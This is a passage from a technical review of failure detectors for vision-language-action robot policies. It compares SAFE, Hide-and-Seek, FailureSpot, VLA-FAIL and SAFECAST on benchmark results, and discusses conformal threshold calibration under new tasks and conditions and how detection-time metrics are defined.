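| SAFE-LSTM | 72.5% | 84.5% | 71.1% | 80.1% | 77.0% | 58.7% |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 69.5% | 84.6% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 73.9% | 59.5% |
| logpZO | 52.9% | 83.1% | 73.2% | 74.7% | 71.0% | 52.2% |

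SAFE-MLP's average in simulation is about four points higher than the best embedding distance's. Most of this lead comes from SimplerEnv, where each split tests only one new task per robot and the standard deviations are 8 and 12 points. On the three LIBERO settings, SAFE-MLP averages 75.7% and the embedding distance averages 74.8%.

The embedding distances use the labelled failures too, so the comparison also doesn't show how much those failures help. The nearest-neighbour score, for example, is the distance to stored vectors from successes minus the distance to stored vectors from failures. The researchers adapted logpZO in the same way, by training one model on successes and another on failures. The four points measure the benefit of training a classifier when both methods have the same labels.

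Good results on held-out tasks do not show that a detector would recognise a new kind of failure, because a new task can contain the same failures as the training tasks. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, inspected failed LIBERO-10 episodes and found that each policy has its own typical failures. Pi-0 often repeats an unsuccessful grasp, pi-0-FAST swings the arm around, and OpenVLA stalls.

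### Good steps with a failure label

SAFE's failure label also covers the good steps in a failed episode, such as those before the robot dropped the pot. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many steps this affects by using the multimodal model GPT-5.2 to mark the start of each failure in recorded videos. On LIBERO-10, the failure began on average 40% of the way through OpenVLA's failed episodes and 48% of the way through pi-0's.

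Whether these early labels are wrong depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to estimate the probability that the episode will eventually fail, the final outcome is the right target at every step. For example, if three of ten episodes with the same normal approach later fail, a classifier trained with unweighted cross-entropy should learn a score of 30% for that approach. If the score is meant to indicate that an error has already occurred, failure labels before the error are wrong.

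When data are scarce, the early labels can cause errors even in predicting final outcomes. With 210 training episodes, a network may link failure to incidental details of the approach, such as an object's position. Labelling individual steps would reduce this risk, but someone would have to watch each video and decide when the episode started to go wrong.

### Finding the informative step without extra labels

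Hide-and-Seek, the detector of Park and colleagues, needs only the outcome of each episode. It assumes that a failed episode contains at least one step that looks worse than anything in a successful one. For each pair of a failed and a successful episode, the main training loss is

max(0, m − highest score in the failed episode + highest score in the successful episode),

where the margin m is 1. The loss doesn't specify which step should have the highest score, so the network can settle on whichever step best separates failures from successes. It also matches the alarm rule well, since a constant threshold raises an alarm exactly when an episode's highest score exceeds it.

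An additional loss shapes the scores over the rest of the failed episode. It uses the step with the sharpest rise in score as the estimated start of the failure, and pushes the average score from that step onwards to exceed the earlier average by a margin m′. Training uses only the main loss for the first 50 passes through the data, because the sharpest rise is a poor estimate of when the failure starts until the model has learned useful scores.

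Suppose a failed episode has the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, and a successful one peaks at 0.3. The main loss is 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. Reducing it raises the 0.7 in the failed episode and lowers the 0.3 in the successful one. Only the additional loss affects the other steps. The failed episode's score rises most sharply at the third step. The average score is 0.2 before that step and 0.6 from that step on, so with m′ = 0.5, the additional loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1.

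Park and colleagues compared the detector with SAFE and other methods, using a functional band and averaging over α = 15%, 20% and 25%. VLABench is another simulated benchmark for instruction-following policies. Cube and Kitchen are two sets of four tasks on a real xArm 6, with 62 and 58 failures that the researchers did not provoke. The table shows balanced accuracy on held-out tasks:

| Policy and test | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Best other baseline | Hide-and-Seek |
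|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 68.6% | 77.5% | 67.1% | 83.4% |
| pi-0, LIBERO-10 | 60.9% | 80.1% | 73.2% | 89.2% |
| pi-0.5, VLABench | 48.4% | 64.1% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| pi-0.5, real Cube tasks | 71.4% | 79.7% | 68.1% | 91.4% |
| pi-0.5, real Kitchen tasks | 59.5% | 87.8% | 83.7% | 97.2% |

Hide-and-Seek beats SAFE-MLP by 6 to 12 points in every row, but on VLABench it is less than a point better than the cosine distance to stored vectors. The real-robot tests are small, with one held-out task of 40 episodes per split.

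To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers trained the same recurrent network with a margin loss on every step. Balanced accuracy, averaged over training and held-out tasks, was 19 points lower for both OpenVLA and pi-0. This is strong evidence that the choice of steps matters for a recurrent network.

A network without memory, trained with Hide-and-Seek's losses, did worse than SAFE-MLP. It scored each step separately and reached 76.5% for OpenVLA and 74.3% for pi-0. SAFE-MLP, which trains on uniform labels but accumulates its outputs, averaged 79.9% and 83.6% over the same tasks. The running sum probably makes up for some of the label problem, because a few misleading steps have little effect on a total over the whole episode. Hide-and-Seek's advantage thus comes from combining its losses with a network that remembers earlier steps.

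The main loss alone gave 82.5% for OpenVLA and 85.6% for pi-0, and the additional loss raised these to 84.3% and 88.8%. The choice of internal policy layer made little difference. For OpenVLA, the better layers were within about three points of one another, and averaging all layers did as well as using the best one.

### Labelling steps in a few episodes

FailureSpot uses a small number of step-level labels. Ma and colleagues label a step as failing when the robot no longer makes meaningful progress, for example because it has missed the object or become stuck. If the robot recovers and completes the task, only the steps between the error and the recovery get this label. A successful episode can therefore contain failing steps, which a single label for the whole episode cannot show.

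Training has two stages:

1. The researchers compute a rough failure label for every step from the policy's actions alone. It adds up the mismatch between overlapping chunks, the average size of the predicted actions and the average size of the executed ones, each with a smoothed copy. They rescale the result to a value between 0 and 1 and train a small network to predict it from the VLA's internal vectors.
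2. They use this network to find the episodes with the most uncertain predictions, measured by average entropy. A person labels every step of those episodes, and the network trains further on these labels.

The test trained on three LIBERO-10 tasks and held out the other seven, which is harder than the split in *SAFE*, where seven tasks were for training and three were held out. The three training tasks supplied 150 episodes, 90 of them used for training. The paper describes the labelling budget both as 15% of all 150 episodes (about 23) and as 15% of the training episodes (about 14). SAFE needs a success or failure label for all 90 training episodes, but those labels take much less work than the ones counted in the budget.

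The next table compares the ROC-AUC on held-out tasks, for whole episodes and for individual steps:

| Detector | pi-0, episodes | pi-0, steps | pi-0-FAST, episodes | pi-0-FAST, steps | OpenVLA, episodes | OpenVLA, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 67.7% | 76.6% | 69.5% | 81.9% | 54.5% | 64.7% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 63.2% | 70.0% | 73.4% | 65.2% | 57.2% | 67.7% |
| FailureSpot-MLP | 81.8% | 90.5% | 82.6% | 85.8% | 50.3% | 63.0% |
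| FailureSpot-LSTM | 78.6% | 84.3% | 78.3% | 84.4% | 56.1% | 66.5% |

FailureSpot is clearly better for pi-0 and pi-0-FAST, but SAFE-LSTM is slightly better for OpenVLA on both measures. The step-level comparison is biased towards FailureSpot, which was trained on the test's definition of a failing step, whereas SAFE was trained to predict final outcomes. The episode columns are therefore a fairer comparison. For pi-0-FAST, logpZO reached 81.1% on episodes using only outcome labels, so labelling steps helps little for that policy.

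SAFE's results for OpenVLA are also far below the 72 to 73% reported in the SAFE paper. Training on three tasks instead of seven is a likely reason, although the two evaluations may differ in other ways.

The rough labels have an odd weakness. Ma and colleagues point out that very small actions can mean a frozen robot and very large ones an uncontrolled movement. But their formula is a weighted sum, so if the weights are positive, a frozen robot gets a low failure label. The following results for the version without memory fit this explanation. They are step-level ROC-AUC values, averaged over training tasks and held-out tasks:

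| Training | pi-0 | pi-0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough labels only | 33.7% | 71.1% | 57.1% |
| Rough labels, then step labels for random episodes | 79.5% | 72.3% | 60.5% |
| Episode labels, then step labels for uncertain episodes | 87.0% | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| Rough labels, then step labels for uncertain episodes | 92.9% | 83.5% | 68.8% |

Used alone, the rough labels work for pi-0-FAST, whose failures involve large swings, but are worse than chance for pi-0. They are still useful as a starting point, perhaps because the network learns from them which features relate to movement and the human labels then correct the direction. Selecting uncertain episodes instead of random ones adds 8 to 13 points for the same amount of human work.

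Ma and colleagues did not test their detector against Hide-and-Seek, and the two papers use different splits and measures. Hide-and-Seek takes less work to try for a developer who already has outcome labels, because no one has to watch videos step by step.

### VLA-FAIL and the value of recorded failures

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that needs no failed episodes. Like SAFE, it uses vectors from the VLA's last layer, but it measures their Mahalanobis distance to vectors from the fine-tuning demonstrations. It computes a separate distance for each future action in the chunk and keeps the largest.

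In a flow-matching policy, these vectors depend on both the observation and the random starting noise. VLA-FAIL therefore computes them at the start of the flow path, always with the same noise sample, so only a change in the observation can change the score. This takes one extra pass through the network, which can run in parallel with the normal prediction.

A separate score compares overlapping action chunks. It divides the mismatch in the gripper's predicted position by the range of positions in the new chunk, because a one-centimetre error matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. Strong smoothing keeps a single change of plan from triggering an alarm. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. VLA-FAIL increased pi-0.5's computing time from 77 to 78 milliseconds on an RTX 5090 graphics card.

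Seligmann and colleagues tested pi-0.5 on six real tasks with about 80 episodes each. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if most alarms are real even at thresholds that catch most failures. Averaged over the six tasks, it was 0.83 for the chunk comparison alone, 0.72 for the Mahalanobis distance alone and 0.77 for the combination. In simulation, on a version of LIBERO with many disturbances, the averages for pi-0.5 were 0.75, 0.64 and 0.72. The chunk comparison alone did better on average for pi-0.5, although the researchers consider the combination more reliable across tasks. The Mahalanobis distance helped more when the robot kept retrying the same action or fell back on a default movement.

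VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which the robot stops confidently or ignores its instruction, because neither the actions nor the policy's internal vectors look unusual. Training on recorded failures might help if the internal vectors differ at all between these episodes and successful ones. The main experiments in *VLA-FAIL* don't test this because they don't include SAFE.

Rao and colleagues compared SAFE, which is trained on labelled failures, with their own denoising score. For pi-0.5, SAFE flagged far more failures on RoboCasa but slightly fewer on LIBERO, and the two were nearly level on average. The benefit of labelled failures therefore seems to depend heavily on the policy and its tasks.

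## Using a calibrated detector on new tasks and in new environments

Users run vision-language-action models on instructions and in rooms that the calibration data doesn't include. To stay useful there, a detector must meet two conditions, either of which can hold without the other: its score must still rank failures above successes, and its threshold must still lie above the scores of most successful episodes.

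Suppose brighter lighting adds 0.3 to the score of every episode. The order of the scores and the ROC-AUC stay the same, but if the threshold was 0.2 above the usual peak score of a successful episode, most successes now trigger an alarm. A score drawn at random at every step would have the same false-alarm rate in any lighting, but it would not separate failures from successes.

A score can also rank episodes perfectly within each task but poorly across tasks. Suppose successes peak at 1 and failures at 2 on one task, while successes peak at 3 and failures at 4 on another. The ROC-AUC is 100% for each task but only 75% for equal numbers of episodes from both, because failures on the first task score lower than successes on the second. A single threshold that flags no successes then misses half of the failures.

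### A task missing from the calibration set

The rank proof requires the new episode to be exchangeable with the calibration episodes. If a user calibrates on seven tasks and then asks the robot to do a new one, such as unfolding a cloth, the calibration data don't limit how high successful episodes of the new task can score. All of them could score above the threshold, and the calibration set would be the same.

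*SAFE* tested functional bands calibrated on the training tasks by applying them to held-out tasks. On two of the five combinations of policy and test bed, the share of successful runs that raised no alarm was close to 1 − α. On the other three, including the real robot, this share was lower, so the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen α. None of the competing scores kept the false alarm rate within α on all five combinations either.

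Balanced accuracy can transfer to new tasks better than the guarantee does, as it did for Hide-and-Seek on held-out OpenVLA tasks. But how well it transfers depends on the score. In the same test by Park and colleagues, the balanced accuracy of the cosine distance to stored embeddings fell from 75.8% on familiar tasks to 63.9% on held-out ones.

A guarantee is possible if the tasks themselves are random draws. If a user draws tasks from the same pool as future tasks and records one successful episode of each, the maximum scores from these tasks and from a newly drawn one are exchangeable, and the rank proof applies with tasks in place of episodes. At α = 10%, the user needs at least nine tasks. Recording 50 episodes of each of seven tasks does not make up for the two missing tasks, because the 350 episodes contain only seven examples of how tasks differ. With one episode from each of the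 seven, the lowest limit the proof can give is 1/8, or 12.5%.

The calibration tasks must also be ones the detector was not trained on. *SAFE* picks its held-out tasks at random, but its calibration episodes come from tasks the detector was trained on. The detector has learned to give low scores to successes on those tasks, which may explain part of the excess false alarms.

### An average that hides a bad task

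Even a valid guarantee over randomly drawn tasks limits only the average. Suppose ten tasks are equally frequent among a robot's successful episodes. On nine of them the false-alarm rate is 2%, and on the tenth it is 80%. The average is

(9 × 2% + 80%)/10 = 9.8%,

which satisfies a limit of 10%. Someone who uses the robot only for the tenth task sees four out of five successful attempts interrupted.

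False alarms on a difficult task are easier to miss in the pooled rate, because the task contributes fewer successes to the average. If the robot attempts all ten tasks equally often but succeeds in 90% of attempts on nine of them and 28% on the tenth, the tenth task supplies only 3.3% of the successes. The pooled false-alarm rate is then 4.6%, although the rate on the tenth task is unchanged.

This could happen with Lee and Har's pooled threshold, which is the second-highest of the maximum scores from 50 successful episodes, five on each of ten tasks. If one task scored far above the others, its episodes would have the five highest maximums. A new success on that task would exceed the threshold with probability 2/6, or 33%, and successes on the other nine would almost never trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate averaged across the ten tasks would be about 3.3%, within their 5% limit. The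 threshold would also be too high to catch many failures on the other nine tasks.

### One threshold per task

Calibrating each task separately solves this problem, because each threshold then has its own guarantee. Huang and colleagues did this for their surgical tasks. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, who compare flow-matching models, also set a constant threshold for each task.

Per-task calibration requires at least 9 successful episodes per task at α = 10%, or 19 at α = 5%. For the 120 RoboLab tasks, that is at least 1,080 successes at α = 10%. At pi-0.5's overall success rate of 28%, collecting them would take about 3,900 attempts, and some tasks might never yield nine successes. Per-task calibration also gives up the main advantage of a multitask detector, because it provides no threshold for an instruction that nobody has tried.

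Having many thresholds also makes it likely that at least one is far off. With nine independent successes per task, a task's realised false-alarm rate exceeds 20% with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%. Across ten tasks, the chance that at least one exceeds 20% is 76%.

A compromise is to calibrate the detector separately for each group of similar tasks, such as all those that involve drawers. The user can then collect nine successes per group instead of nine per task. The guarantee holds only on average within each group, so the detector can still perform badly on an individual task.

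### New conditions in FAIL-Detect

The surroundings can also change while the task stays the same. In simulation, Xu and colleagues found that bands calibrated under familiar conditions still worked after the camera moved 10 cm. On real robots, the same approach often failed. Some tests used a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, and others used a green towel with a policy that had trained only with white and grey ones.

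The policies still completed 58% of attempts with the crumpled towel and, depending on the policy, 52% or 76% with the green one. But with thresholds set under familiar conditions, most scores triggered alarms in too many successful attempts, and some did so in nearly all of them. The researchers suggest that the real policies were more sensitive to these changes than the simulated ones were to the moved camera.

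They therefore also computed a separate band for each condition from successes under that condition, which worked better on the real robots. For the crumpled towel, 4 successes set the mean curve and 13 set the width of the band. For the green towel, 6 set the mean curve and 14 set the width. Both widths were set with fewer than the 19 successes that α = 5% requires.

Calibrating a separate threshold for each condition requires attempts under that condition. At a 58% success rate, the 17 successes with the crumpled towel correspond to about 29 attempts. The robot also has to identify which condition it is in, which is easy if a person lays out a green towel but harder if the light fades during the afternoon. Successes under difficult conditions have higher scores, so the thresholds for those conditions are higher and can miss failures with moderately high scores.

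### Slow and jerky successes

Xu and colleagues report that many of their false alarms occurred in successful episodes that were slow or jerky, and they suggest that such episodes should perhaps count as failures.

There is a good case for this. A robot that shakes while carrying a full cup may spill it next time, so an operator may want to know even if nothing spills on this attempt. If a towel takes three times as long as usual to fold, the attempt may be useless to a business that needs it done on schedule.

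But relabelling after the test makes any detector look better. Suppose a detector flags 25 of 29 successes and 20 of 21 failures, so its false-alarm rate is 86%. If the researchers then decide that 20 of the flagged successes were really failures, the detector has flagged 5 of 9 successes and 40 of 41 failures. Its false-alarm rate drops to 56%, although the alarms are the same.

Developers should therefore define success before calibration, for example with a time limit and a maximum level of jerk, and apply the same definition to calibration and test episodes. The threshold's guarantee would then cover only smooth, timely successes. Alternatively, a developer could keep the label for task success and monitor quality with a second score, so that the operator could see whether the robot is likely to fail or is only moving badly.

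### Collecting altered episodes with SAFECAST

Instead of waiting for conditions to change, a developer can change them deliberately. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, extend SAFE in this way:

1. Alter the scene, for example by adding distracting objects, or reword the instruction without changing its meaning.
2. Run the unchanged policy again and label each new episode as a success or failure.
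3. Discard training episodes in which the gripper's path nearly duplicates an earlier one.
4. Train SAFE's classifier on the original and altered episodes together.
5. Calibrate the functional band on original and altered successes that the classifier has not trained on.

The policy has to run again because a reworded instruction may lead to different actions and a different outcome. Editing the recorded images or text would not show those differences.

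The test conditions differed more strongly from the original ones, including new objects, new tasks, clutter and changed lighting. The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which is twice the number of flagged failures divided by the number of failures plus the number of alarms. A perfect detector scores 1. The table averages F1 over values of α from 10% to 90%.

| Method | pi-0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | pi-0, real robot | pi-0-FAST, real robot |
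|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered episodes in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Altered episodes in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always predicting failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

On the real robot with pi-0, SAFECAST raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but a detector that always predicted failure would score 0.73, which implies that about 58% of the test episodes failed. F1 does not count successes correctly left unflagged, so constant alarms score well when failures are common. Such a detector would be useless, but the comparison shows that SAFECAST still missed many failures.

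The average also includes settings that few users would choose, since α = 90% accepts an alarm in nine out of ten successful runs. At α = 10%, F1 for the real pi-0 was 0.17 with SAFE and 0.30 with SAFECAST. If at least 40% of the alarms were correct, the detectors flagged roughly a tenth and a fifth of the failures, respectively. The classifier's main problem under changed conditions was therefore that it missed too many failures, which was not the main problem with the scores in FAIL-Detect.

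Using altered episodes only in training gave an F1 of 0.45 at the same α, better than using them in calibration as well. This is plausible if successes under altered conditions have higher scores, because including them in calibration raises the threshold. The higher threshold may be right for controlling false alarms even though it lowers F1.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a ROC-AUC of 0.38 for SAFECAST and 0.26 for SAFE on the real pi-0. These values are not comparable with those in *SAFE*, where 0.5 is chance, because they measure the area under only the part of the ROC curve covered by varying α. If the false-alarm rate ranges only from 10% to 50%, even a detector that catches every failure scores 0.4. A higher value can therefore mean better ranking, or only that the false-alarm rate covered a wider range.

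Part of the gain may simply come from more data. For the real pi-0, the original training set has 44 episodes, and the altered episodes add 32. More variety did not always help. In further simulated tests, pooling many kinds of visual and language changes generally worked less well than using only distracting objects and rewordings.

Simulation can supply some of the data. A classifier trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on altered real episodes reached an average F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated on the smaller real dataset.

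Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore exchangeability. The band would have a guarantee if later episodes came from the same mixture of original and altered conditions, but a new kind of clutter or a change in how often each condition occurs would change that mixture.

### Unchanged thresholds on LIBERO-PRO

Lee and Har's weight-perturbation detector needs no altered episodes. The table shows its results on LIBERO-PRO with the threshold from the original tasks, averaged over the four suites for each kind of change:

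| What changed | Policy's success rate | ROC-AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of objects | 27% | 83.6% | 74.3% |
| Surrounding scene | 60% | 84.3% | 72.6% |
| Appearance of objects | 86% | 91.9% | 80.9% |

The ranking transferred fairly well to all three. Lee and Har don't report the false-alarm rate separately, so the results don't show how far it moved from the 5% they had calibrated for.

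In one clear case from their comparison, the ranking transferred but the threshold did not. When the scene changed in the Spatial suite, PCA-kmeans had the highest ROC-AUC of the five scores, at 94.8%, but its balanced accuracy was only 68.2%. An ROC-AUC that high implies that some threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of at least 84%. The threshold used had been set from the familiar successes, and finding a better one would have required episodes from the new scene.

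On the Object suite, neither the ranking nor the threshold of the scores for unfamiliar observations worked after the scene changed. The policy still succeeded in 76% of episodes. PCA-kmeans and RND had balanced accuracies of 51%, and when they flagged a failure, they raised the alarm on average within the first 4% of the episode. The new background was probably unfamiliar from the first image, regardless of what the robot did next.

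### Reweighting the calibration episodes

Weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee when familiar conditions become more or less common. Each calibration episode gets a weight w, which is the frequency of its conditions in use divided by their frequency during calibration. The conformal p-value becomes

p = (w_new + total weight of calibration episodes with M ≥ M_new) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration episodes),

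where M is an episode's maximum score. The detector raises an alarm when p ≤ α. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule.

Suppose a user has 20 calibration successes, 4 in dim light and 16 in bright light, but 60% of later successes occur in dim light. Each dim episode gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each bright one a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the calibration weights total 20. For a new dim episode, the smallest possible p-value is 3/(20 + 3), or 13%, so at α = 10% the detector can never raise an alarm in dim light. It would need a total calibration weight of at least 27, or about 27 episodes in the same proportions, instead of the 9 needed without weighting.

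The method assumes that successful episodes in dim light score the same way in use as they did during calibration, and only their frequency has changed. It also assumes that the user knows the weights. These are difficult to estimate from camera images, and errors in them weaken the guarantee. Most importantly, every condition in use must have occurred during calibration. If the calibration set has no episodes with a green towel, no weighting can correct for that, so the method does not help with entirely new tasks.

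### Adjusting alpha after each episode

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the working level αᵢ after each successful episode:

αᵢ₊₁ = αᵢ + γ(α − errᵢ),

where errᵢ is 1 if the episode triggered a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A false alarm lowers αᵢ, which raises the threshold. Over N successes, the realised false-alarm rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γN), even if the conditions change in the least favourable way.

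With α = α₁ = 10% and γ = 0.05, this difference is at most 19 percentage points after 100 successes and 1.9 points after 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weak for a robot that has just started a new task, and it does not cover missed failures. Three false alarms in a row lower αᵢ from 10% to −3.5%, which makes the threshold infinite. Each success without an alarm then raises αᵢ by only 0.5 points. With 50 calibration episodes, the detector raises no alarms during the next eleven successes and misses every failure in between.

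The method needs to know errᵢ, which is a particular problem for failure detection because when the robot stops at an alarm, nobody finds out whether the attempt would have succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest, as future work, adjusting α during an episode, but the outcome that would guide the adjustment is unknown until the episode ends.

Forecasting problems provide this feedback automatically, because a robot that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second can check the prediction one second later. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) builds on such work, which includes planning among moving agents and navigation around people.

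*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) cautions that conformal guarantees do not necessarily hold when the deployment distribution changes. No published work appears to have tested weighted or adaptive conformal prediction on failure detection for learned robot policies. A useful test of the adaptive method would have to let the robot continue under supervision after at least some alarms, so that researchers could see which of those alarms were false.

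## Early warning against false alarms

A limit on false alarms doesn't determine when true alarms come. Suppose the gripper picks up the ring too close to its edge, the ring slips out four seconds later, and the arm carries on to the peg without it. An alarm during the poor grasp predicts the failure while the robot still has time to put the ring down and try again. An alarm as the ring slips detects the failure at its onset. An alarm while the empty gripper pushes down on the peg only detects a failure that has already happened. Most published detection rates count all three equally.

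To tell an early warning from a false alarm, someone has to mark when the failure begins in each recording, and papers use different rules for this. Ma and colleagues mark the moment the robot first clearly departs from the task, for example by missing an object or standing idle. The annotators for *SAFE* marked the moment they would have taken over. If the robot froze or kept missing its grasp, they gave it a few seconds or a few attempts to recover. If an attempt looked fine but ran out of time, they marked the end of the episode. An alarm one second after the arm freezes is therefore late under Ma and colleagues' rule but early under *SAFE*'s.

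### Three detection times for the same five failures

This example uses five failed episodes with a time limit of 20 seconds. The lead time is the time of failure onset minus the time of the first alarm, so a negative value means the alarm came after the failure began.

| Failed episode | Onset | First alarm | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| 2 | 8 s | 9 s | −1 s |
| 3 | 15 s | 11 s | 4 s |
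| 4 | 13 s | 16 s | −3 s |
| 5 | 10 s | none | none |

*FIPER* averages the alarm times of the flagged failures only and divides by the maximum episode length, which gives 10/20, or 0.50. *SAFE* counts a missed failure as an alarm at the very end, which gives (4 + 9 + 11 + 16 + 20)/(5 × 20), or 0.60. Measured from the labelled onsets, the four alarms have a mean lead time of 0.5 seconds, although two came too late to be warnings.

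Now suppose a better detector raises the same four alarms and also flags the fifth failure, at 18 seconds. The averages include this late alarm, so FIPER's detection time worsens from 0.50 to 0.58 and the mean lead time falls from 0.5 to −1.2 seconds. Only the measure in *SAFE* improves, from 0.60 to 0.58.

The choice of definition can change a published ranking too. FIPER's constant threshold looked slightly faster than its conformal band (0.45 against 0.47) but flagged fewer failures (59% against 72%). Counting each miss as 1, as *SAFE* does, gives roughly 0.68 for the constant threshold and 0.62 for the band, which makes the band faster.

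### Moving along the trade-off with alpha

Raising α lowers the threshold, so alarms come earlier and more often. *SAFE* shows this effect by plotting balanced accuracy against detection time on held-out tasks, with one point for each α.

Balanced accuracy is close to 50% at both ends of such a curve. With a very strict α, the detector almost never raises an alarm, so its detection time is close to 1. With α near 100%, it flags nearly every episode immediately, so its detection time is close to 0. Between these ends, a good detector's balanced accuracy rises well above 50% at an early detection time. The two versions of SAFE had the best curves for OpenVLA on LIBERO and for pi-0 on SimplerEnv. For pi-0 and pi-0-FAST on LIBERO, they were about as good as the best alternative.

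Raising the false-alarm limit α makes alarms earlier, and it reduces balanced accuracy only when α is already above the value at which balanced accuracy peaks. A limit of α = 1% may be below that value. If so, raising it would make alarms earlier and also improve balanced accuracy, because the additional failures caught would outweigh the additional false alarms. Whether those false alarms are acceptable depends on how much each one disrupts the work.

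The researchers also compared SAFE-MLP's alarms at α = 15% with the annotators' labels. With both pi-0 and pi-0-FAST, the detector could raise alarms before the labelled failure. For pi-0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after only one timestep. The robot has hardly moved by then, so those alarms must be based on the task or the starting scene. They may help in deciding whether to attempt a task, but they are not evidence that the detector detects when an attempt starts to go wrong.

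### Timestep-wise accuracy

Timestep-wise accuracy, the main measure of Römer and colleagues, rewards early alarms for a simple reason. If a detector flags a failed episode of length T at time t, its verdict is right only from t onwards, which is a fraction 1 − t/T of the time. For P failures and N successes, the formula is

TWA = ½ · [ (1/P) · Σ(1 − tᵢ/T) + (successes without an alarm)/N ],

where the sum runs over the flagged failures. The five failures above earn 0.80, 0.55, 0.45, 0.20 and 0, an average of 0.40. If the detector leaves 90% of successes alone, its timestep-wise accuracy is 0.65, while its balanced accuracy is 0.85. The average of 0.40 is also one minus the detection time as *SAFE* defines it, so this measure does penalise missed failures.

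A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that flags every episode at the first step. If every failure began halfway through its episode, a detector that flagged each one at its onset and never interrupted a success would score 0.75, and it could score higher only by flagging failures before they began.

The formula also fixes how much early detection counts relative to false alarms. In a twenty-second episode, flagging all failures two seconds sooner raises the score as much as avoiding false alarms in 10% of successful episodes. In the rope-folding test, PCA-kmeans scored 0.64 by flagging every failure almost immediately, but it also interrupted 70% of successes. logpZO scored 0.58, flagging 54% of failures and interrupting only 24% of successes. Few operators would prefer PCA-kmeans here, despite its higher score. Römer and colleagues themselves note that the right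 balance differs between surgery, where early alarms may justify more interruptions, and a warehouse, where a person has to check each false alarm.

### How episode length can imitate detection

Failed episodes usually last longer than successful ones, which gives any detector more chances to raise an alarm in them. Suppose a score is pure noise and crosses its threshold with probability 0.002 at each step, independently of the other steps. If successes last 150 steps and failures 500, the shares of episodes with an alarm are

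1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰ = 26% of successes and 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ = 63% of failures.

The balanced accuracy is (63% + 74%)/2, or 0.69, even though the score contains no information. The ROC-AUC is misleading too. If a 500-step failure and a 150-step success have independent scores at every step, the highest score is equally likely to occur at any of the 650 steps, so it falls in the failed episode with probability 500/650, or 77%. Cutting both episodes off after 150 steps brings both metrics back to chance.

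A timer does even better than noise. Its failure score is the number of steps so far, with a constant threshold calibrated on successful episodes. The rank proof applies, so the timer has the same false-alarm guarantee as any other score, and it flags every failure that outlasts the threshold. On the ring-and-peg task of Xu and colleagues, where attempts averaged 151 steps with a standard deviation of 20, a timer set to 200 steps would probably interrupt few successes. It would still raise alarms much earlier than STAC with a constant threshold, which raised them at step 352 on average. High balanced accuracy is therefore impressive only if the alarms come well before a timer's would.

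### Which studies correct for length

*SAFE* and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues cut each episode to the length of the task's shortest one, which removes this advantage from their ROC-AUC results on LIBERO. On SimplerEnv and the real arm, *SAFE* instead runs every episode of a task for the same number of steps, even if the robot has already succeeded. *SAFE* describes the cut only for the ROC-AUC results, so its LIBERO curves of balanced accuracy against detection time may still benefit from differences in length.

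Ma and colleagues describe no correction for their LIBERO results. The same problem can also affect their accuracy for individual steps, because any step later than the end of the longest success must come from a failed episode.

Cutting the recordings short can remove the failure itself. If the fastest success takes 150 steps and the ring slips at step 200 of another episode, the shortened recording of that episode ends before anything has gone wrong. A detector that would have caught the slip promptly gets no credit for it. For late failures, the corrected ROC-AUC therefore measures only how well a detector predicts a failure before it happens.

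### Summing scores over an episode or a window

How a detector combines its scores over time affects how quickly it detects failures and how much it depends on episode length. Suppose the score is normally 1 at each prediction, with one harmless spike to 5 in each successful episode of 20 predictions. In a failing episode, the score rises to 3 at the tenth prediction and stays there.

- **Single scores.** The threshold has to be at least 5 to tolerate the spike, so the detector never notices the failure.
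- **A running sum.** A success ends at 24. The failing episode has a sum of 9 before the rise and passes 24 at the sixth prediction after it begins to fail, counting the tenth as the first.
- **A window of five predictions.** The sum in a success never exceeds 9. The failing episode passes 9 at the third raised score.

The running sum also raises an alarm at the 25th prediction of any episode whose score stays at 1 throughout, so in that case the alarm depends only on how long the episode has run.

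In tests by Römer and colleagues, summing scores over the whole episode delayed the alarms, and it worked much better on tasks whose failures lasted much longer than their successes. They also compared windows with single scores, using the per-step threshold. Single scores raised alarms only slightly earlier than windows did, and they raised false alarms in most successful episodes.

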